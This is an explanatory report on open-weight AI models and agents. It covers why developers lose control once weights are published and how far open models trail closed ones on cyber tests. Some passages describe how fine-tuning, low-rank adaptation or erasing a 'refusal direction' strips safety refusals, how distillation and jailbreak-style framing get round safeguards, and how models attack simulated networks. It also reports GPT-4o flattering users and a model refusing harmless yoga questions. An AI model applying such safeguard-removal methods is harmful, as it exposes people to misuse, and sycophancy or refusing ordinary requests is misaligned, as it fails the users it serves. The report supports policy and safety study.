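# Uncontrolled spread of general-purpose AI agents: why open release and fine-tuning make oversight hard

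## What an AI agent is and what control its developer has

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out with software tools and reacting to the results. It is built around a general-purpose AI model, the kind also used in chatbots. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, while an agent can find the receipt, fill in the return form and book the collection. Some companies offer their models only through their own online services, but others publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, alter it and build an agent from it. How much control the original developer then keeps depends on what a model is.

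A model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them, and whoever has the weights can run the model. During training, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly each time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the finished file at 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's drive,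 and the model can run on a single high-end chip.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are one kind of safeguard, or measure against misuse. Other safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model. Anyone else who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it. The result is called a derivative model, and the person or firm that made it is called a downstream modifier. Fine-tuning a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

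### From model to agent

On its own, a language model turns text into text. It reads and writes in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and its context window limits how many it can handle at once. For gpt-oss-120b the limit is 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel. To act, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaffold as usually simple software. It writes prompts for the model and converts the model's answers into commands that a browser, a mail program or another system accepts. Memory can be just a file of notes that the scaffold puts back into the context window when the agent needs them.

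One task that Google previewed for an agent in May 2024 was returning a pair of shoes. To do this, the scaffold first assembles a text from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this text and writes a command to search the mailbox for the receipt. The scaffold runs the search and adds the receipt to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the receipt, and writes a command to open the shop's return page. On later passes, it writes commands to enter the order number and book a collection. If the page shows that the return period has ended, the model may instead write to the shop to ask for an exception. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a preset limit.

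Nobody writes out an agent's sequence of steps in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call this sequence an execution path and point out that the same agent can take a different path each time it does the same task, in a handful of steps or in thousands. The steps also affect one another. Reading a customer database is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the data, and a check on single steps can miss the leak.

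Agents are also more likely to fail at tasks with more steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a twenty-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. In 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. That result is now dated, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful, more common and more important to the economy.

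The firm or person that puts an agent to use is its deployer, and often has no connection with the model's developer. If the model is available only as a service, every pass of the loop sends the accumulated text to the computers that run the model, even when the scaffold runs on the deployer's own machine. A deployer who has downloaded the weights can run the whole loop in private.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

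A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer runs or authorises. Some closed models are available only in an app. Customers' software can use others through a programming interface (API), and a few developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, and then run and modify. Closed models have tended to reach a given level of ability first, and the time until an open-weight model matches them is called the lag.

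A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, and its licence doesn't restrict use. Most models that companies advertise as open don't meet this standard. Without the data and code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. But the weights matter most for control, because they are enough to run and retrain the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control, citing allegations that Chinese users applied Meta's open-weight models to military purposes although the licence forbade it.

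### The developer's means of control after launch

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on what companies can do when a launched model turns out to be dangerous, lists options that range from blocking one user to cutting the power in the data centre. These options assume that the developer itself serves the model. The table groups them with the monitoring they depend on and shows what remains of each once the weights are public.

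| Means of control | With a closed model, the developer can | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Monitor requests and answers on its own service | Lost. Download counts do not show what people do with their copies |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Block a dangerous request or answer before it gets through | Lost. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can leave it out |
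| Exclude or ration users | Check identities, ban accounts, cap the number of requests | Lost. A licence can forbid a use, but somebody has to find the user and enforce it |
| Limit functions | Switch off tools, fine-tuning or long inputs | Lost. Whoever runs the model makes these choices |
| Fix faults | Replace the model for every user at once | Partly kept. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
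| Withdraw the model | Shut it down for everyone | Lost for existing copies. The developer can only take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same |

A developer may have the powers in the middle column without using them well. According to the *Threat Intelligence* page of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with suspected links to Russian espionage had targeted more than 20 organisations and had already stolen data from some of them. In another, criminals used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks. Anthropic acted after the harm had begun, but it could see what the attackers were doing, cut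 them off and pass information to the authorities. A developer can do none of this when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Limits on the number of requests matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent sends a new request on each pass of its loop. *Deployment Corrections* illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A company raises its hourly request limit, and home-made agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour begin to work properly. Somebody then uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, and the agents stall again.

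*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's ability to repair two of its models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had already warned in the model card that attackers could retrain the model without any possibility for the company "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

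A developer can withdraw a closed model completely and quickly. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Withdrawing a model costs more as more businesses depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

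The right-hand column needs two qualifications. First, a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor and filter their use of it and ban them, much as a closed developer would, but it loses this control when a customer downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Second, the developer has full control of an open-weight model before release, and every copy includes the changes it made then. OpenAI removed hazardous biological information from the training data of gpt-oss and trained the models to refuse harmful requests, though later fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

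### Why people publish and want open weights

Users benefit from some of the developer's loss of control. When a clinic runs an open model on its own computers, the developer cannot see how it is used, and the clinic does not have to send patient records to an outside company. OpenAI names privacy and cost as reasons open models may matter in global health. The developer also cannot withdraw an open model, so a business that has built on it need not fear a decision like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

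Open release also lets a small firm or a university adapt a finished model to legal drafting or a minority language without paying for the original training. Researchers can examine the weights directly for flaws that a closed service would hide. Casper and colleagues spend most of their paper on the risks, but they credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art system. They also count the decentralisation of power among the benefits.

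The size of the economic gain is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models, so they had to reason by analogy from open-source software. That software accounts for about 2.2% of national output in the long run, according to one 2024 estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The dispute is mainly about stronger models.

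### Three kinds of spread

People use "proliferation" to mean several things. The most literal is copying, in which the same weights end up on more machines, whether the developer published them or somebody leaked or stole them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*.

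People can alter or extend a model as it spreads, so a regulator who had tested the original would not have tested the new versions. They may fine-tune the weights, or leave the weights unchanged and add tools, memory and longer inputs. Soon after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the model on text from an OpenAI model and produced a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600. They took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for making it stayed public.

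The remaining kind is an agent that goes on acting with no operator in charge, because its deployer has lost track of it, lost control of it or abandoned it. An agent built on a closed model can also run unattended, but the model's developer can stop answering the agent's requests. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, someone has to find the machine it runs on to stop it.

Copying alone creates no new abilities, and an agent can be altered on a single computer without spreading further. Most deployed agents have an operator. However, copying, alteration and the absence of an operator compound, because any copy can be altered and any altered copy can become an agent that the original developer never saw.

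### An early statement of the problem

Kembery (2024), *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a master's dissertation at the University of Cambridge, gave an early explanation of why the spread of AI is awkward for regulators. Much of the thinking about AI rules at the time rested on what Kembery calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which powerful models needed enormous data centres, so only a few companies could build them. The amount of computation used in training roughly predicted a model's abilities, so governments could require developers to report or test models above a set threshold. Inspectors could also count the chips, since they are physical objects.

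Kembery uses the acronym SHADOW for five developments that weaken these assumptions. Small models reach a dangerous ability with less computation than the threshold. Hidden models go unreported because they fall below the reporting threshold, evade the rules or come from another jurisdiction. Augmented models gain abilities after training through better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. Decentralised processes spread training or use across many scattered machines. Open-weight models let people skip the expensive training.

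As a result, regulators no longer know who has which abilities, cannot easily enforce rules on so many people in so many countries, and cannot reverse a release. An old model also stays relevant, because somebody may improve it years later. Kembery therefore prefers the image of a "high water mark", where every model below the line still matters, to that of a frontier.

Much of this was a forecast, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. For small models, Kembery relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months). Over five years, that interval implies a reduction of between about 25-fold and 2,500-fold, so it is unclear how quickly a fixed threshold would go out of date. Decentralised computing was marginal in 2024. One marketplace Kembery describes offered 85 chips of a given type,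 while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400 of the same type. The part about open-weight models needed the least forecasting, since Hugging Face already held more than 350,000 models when Kembery wrote. Kembery also warns that rules based on scarce information could concentrate power in a few firms, and asks for measurements of what openness adds for both well-meaning and malicious users.

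## How released models are copied, and how far they trail closed ones

### From upload to running copy

To publish a model, a developer uploads its weights to a hosting site, usually with a licence and a model card that describes the model and how to run it. Anyone can then download the files with a single command. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, installed them on its own cloud servers and never used Z.ai's service, so Z.ai received none of CAISI's requests.

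Users make further copies for ordinary reasons. Some put the files on a second site or share them directly between computers. Others compress the model to run on smaller machines and upload that version under their own names. Companies keep internal copies so their software does not depend on an outside website. File size is only a small obstacle, since a 744-gigabyte model downloads in about 100 minutes at one gigabit per second.

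If the developer later deletes the original, new users have to find the model elsewhere, but every existing copy works as before. Deletion therefore helps most in the first hours, before many people have downloaded the files. The weights are numbers, and the program that reads them is separate, often free software from another organisation. Neither has to contact the developer, so the developer cannot switch off existing copies. It could build an expiry date into its own software, but users could run the weights with a different program. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, describes the loss of control after release as permanent.

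### Fitting a large model into less memory

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a machine's memory. The number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits that store each one determine the space it needs:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 reportedly has 744 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for training, they take up 744 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,488 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how compression changes the hardware a user needs.

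| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |
| 8 | 744 GB | One server with eight H200 chips |
| 4 | 372 GB | Four H200 chips, or a desktop computer with 512 GB of shared memory |
| 2.5 | 232 GB | Two H200 chips, or a desktop with 256 GB and very little to spare |

These are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for the text the model is working on. An eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time, so a machine with enough memory can run it with a modest processor.

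Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights. The software divides the weights into small groups, stores a common scale for each group and replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. Four bits per weight allow 16 values, and two bits allow four. An average of 2.5 bits usually means that the software rounded most weights very coarsely and kept the most sensitive ones more precise.

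Cutting a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 loses little accuracy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, apparently the format Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced the developer's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Four bits can also work well, especially if the developer prepares the model for it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at about 4 bits, which is why its file is so small. In more than 35,000 experiments on older models, *The case for 4-bit Precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) found that 4 bits generally gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. At 3 bits, the loss of accuracy outweighed the memory saved.

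A copy of GLM-5.3 compressed to 2.5 bits per weight to fit on a desktop will therefore probably be weaker than the version in the published tests. How much weaker depends on the model and the rounding method. Compression may affect agents more than chatbots, because a small rise in errors per step compounds over a long task. People with ordinary hardware can also wait for a better small model. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

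### Measuring the lag

How much a released copy matters depends partly on what closed models could already do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. The leading US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December.

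Governments have concentrated on hacking because they fear it and can test for it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The first of its two kinds of test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen could be done by someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

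For the second kind of test, AISI built simulated company networks and let the models attack them without human help. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. AISI gave this test less weight because it had few such networks and none had defenders watching for intruders.

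The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one run with a closed model would therefore cover about 70 runs with V4-Pro. More attempts may partly make up for a weaker model, but they will not help with a step the model can never complete.

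CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a broader range of subjects and found it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results. The overall ranking used results from 35 models and 15 sets of tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty is expected to succeed half the time. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty is expected to succeed about 91% of the time. In the overall ranking, GLM-5.2 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In a separate calculation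 for cyber tasks, it was level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks.

A single ability score can hide large differences between subjects. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of school mathematics problems, against 98.7% for GPT-5.5, but most leading models now get nearly full marks on such problems. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on this test. Developers cannot train a model on questions they haven't seen, so the unpublished test probably better predicts how models will perform on new work.

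CAISI also tested the safeguards trained into GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten long tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through the emails, calendar entries and documents it read, and it resisted newly devised attacks better than the other open-weight models in the comparison. CAISI ran these tests without altering the weights, so the refusal rates apply to the model as released.

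*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) gives a longer estimate, based on an index that combines many cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores behind it in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. The two leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and a difference of two or three points can move the estimate by a month.

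By December the best open-weight models had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights five months later. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model got through the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

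### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main estimates. Where a source gives only the two release dates, the lag is the difference between them.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
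| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. AISI's July estimate measures it up to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch's cyber estimate measures it up to the day of the analysis. A lag measured to the day of analysis grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, which is why Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August. If Lee and Barry had measured the lag only up to its release, their own scores would have given a lag of less than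 six months, close to AISI's range.

The measured lag also depends on how many open and closed models are tested. Scores vary by chance, and the first model to pass a given mark is often one that scored well by chance. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this favours closed models when a test includes more of them, and so exaggerates the lag. Individual scores also carry large uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the general index, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 from April 2026 (158.2), although some of the error probably affects all the models alike.

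All these estimates measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. Defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which may differ. On Epoch's cyber index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165 in April 2026, and no open-weight model had matched it about six months later. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, so a closed developer with a stronger private model is further ahead than its public products suggest.

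It is even harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The lag in AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and July 2026, and its December results suggest that it has stayed about the same since. Epoch's average lag for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the one before to catch that era's first closed model. This finding fits the short lags of 2026, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because three eras provide only two comparisons and Cloutier and colleagues chose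 the models and tests partly by judgement.

Open-weight models may trail closed ones by a different amount in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in cyber tasks than in general, while Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cyber tasks than in general. Epoch AI also found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It then gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model met the office's standards reliably, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Abilities may be easier to copy when developers can train them on automatically checked exercises, as they can for much of coding and hacking. These results cannot be used to reliably estimate the lag in biology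 or persuasion.

### Distillation

Developers can also use a closed model directly to improve a competing one, through distillation. A developer needs only an account with the closed model's service to collect good answers to many prompts, which it then uses to fine-tune its own model. To build a better agent, it collects records of whole tasks, including every command and its result. Distillation is legitimate when the owner of the stronger model allows it. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model R1 to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and published the results.

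OpenAI and Anthropic forbid distillation without permission in their terms of service when the aim is a competing model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers responded in documents published with a *Nature* article on R1 that September. They wrote that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by AI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and details of the requests.

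Alpaca and DeepSeek's own smaller models show that distillation works. Outsiders cannot fully check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic holds the records. Both accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Even if every allegation is true, readers cannot tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved any published model. Anthropic's February statement also did not name Z.ai, whose GLM models produced several of the short lags in the table. Cloutier and colleagues treat distillation as one of several ways to catch up, along with working out what a leading developer has done and reproducing it. If distillation matters, closed developers can lengthen the lag to that extent by checking customers' identities and limiting access, but these measures cannot stop competitors from making the same advances independently.

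### How many people use open-weight models

Nobody has a full count of a released model's users, since private copies don't send usage data to the developer. Download totals are a poor substitute because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, while one download can serve a whole company. The roughly 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b therefore indicate strong interest, but not necessarily 3 million users.

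Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can measure actual use. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This was about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's traffic may have grown by August. Agents use tokens quickly, but at the 100 million that AISI allowed for one simulated attack, 40 trillion tokens would still cover 400,000 runs a day.

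Business use of released models seems to have grown as the models became more capable. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping. For a company with a lot of routine work, a model that is several months behind but costs half as much or less can be the better purchase.

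## How fine-tuning changes a released model and removes its safeguards

A company can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own material, such as an insurer's past claims decisions or a hospital's discharge letters. Other people can use the same technique to make a model better at hacking or to train it to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. All of these effects can result from small changes to the weights, and fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

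### Why retraining a finished model is cheap

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, in steps that each use a small batch of examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory because the software has to store each weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, which is nearly all the memory of eight H200 chips.

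Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, avoids most of this expense. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072, so the software trains 0.8% as many numbers as before. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized matrix, so the correction can change every weight in W. It can't change them independently, because every correction is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. This is often enough, since a finished model already has most of the knowledge it needs for a new task and training mainly changes how it uses that knowledge.

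Low-rank adaptation takes much less memory than training the whole model. If the trained numbers amount to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, they need about 11 gigabytes. The original weights stay fixed during training, so the user can store them at 4 bits each, which takes 35 gigabytes. Everything then fits on a single H200 graphics card. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a case in which low-rank adaptation on one graphics card reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%, at a training cost of less than $200.

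The correction is also easy to pass on. People can share B and A as a small separate file, which anyone with the original model can add to it, or they can add BA to W themselves and publish the result as a complete model. That model has the same size and format as the original and runs at the same speed, so people can't tell from these what the training changed.

### Training that adds ability

Z.ai's latest two models show how much ability further training can add. According to the company's model card for the newer one, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training". The base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, and post-training is everything the developer does to it afterwards. The table gives some of Z.ai's scores for the two models.

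| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| CyberGym (finding known software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitGym (working attacks built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

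The model improved moderately at answering expert questions and finding flaws, and far more at long practical tasks and turning flaws into attacks, where GLM-5.2 had been weak. Z.ai wrote that the cyber abilities grew faster than it had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so it had been aiming for some improvement. A regulator who had only tested GLM-5.2 would have had less information for predicting these gains than Z.ai, which chose the exercises and could watch the scores rise.

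Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, and CAISI had found that the company overstated GLM-5.2's coding ability. But Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also found a clear gain. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it rated GLM-5.2 at 1,508 and GLM-5.3 at 1,769.

The model card does not give the cost of the extra training, which was surely far more than $200. A model practising building attacks needs many exercises that software can check automatically, and it uses a lot of computing time on failed attempts. Few individuals could afford this, but a well-funded company or government agency could. They might not need Z.ai's base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the new model as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2. If that is right, Z.ai started from a file that anyone could already download.

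Adding a narrow harmful ability can be much cheaper. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also cite research identifying language models that had been fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text. The developer later teaches it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may therefore still contain the explanation, and a little more training can make the model provide it.

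*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chat model's refusals can depend on a small part of its internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of thousands of numbers for every token. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a feature of the text, such as its language or topic. The researchers studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and in each they found one direction that controlled whether the model refused. Erasing that direction made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

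The effect varied between models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the largest Qwen model from Alibaba complied with 8.5% before the change and 78% after it. After the change, Meta's Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% when it received its default instructions, which included safety rules, but with 62.9% without those instructions. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave the instructions out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

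Later research has shown that the mechanism is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and erasing one left parts of the refusal mechanism in place. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect: when it refused fewer harmless requests, it also refused fewer harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes related work from 2025 that separated refusing from recognising harm. After an attack had suppressed the refusal, a model's internal activity could still mark a request as harmful. A monitor could perhaps detect that signal, but people who run their own copy of the model can choose not to install one.

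These findings explain why an altered model sometimes keeps a few refusals, but removing safeguards is still not difficult in practice. *Guardrails Under Test* says that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have done the same to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Removal gets harder as models grow, and it can make a model less capable or change its behaviour in other ways. Even a closed model can lose its refusals if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. In one case the article cites, ten harmful examples and a few dollars were enough. The developer can respond by inspecting customers' training data or ending the fine-tuning service.

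### What removing the refusals changes

In a pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*, the charity Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the material. They complied 17% of the time when the tester openly intended harm, but 42% of the time when the tester made the same technical request while claiming to be a researcher. Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

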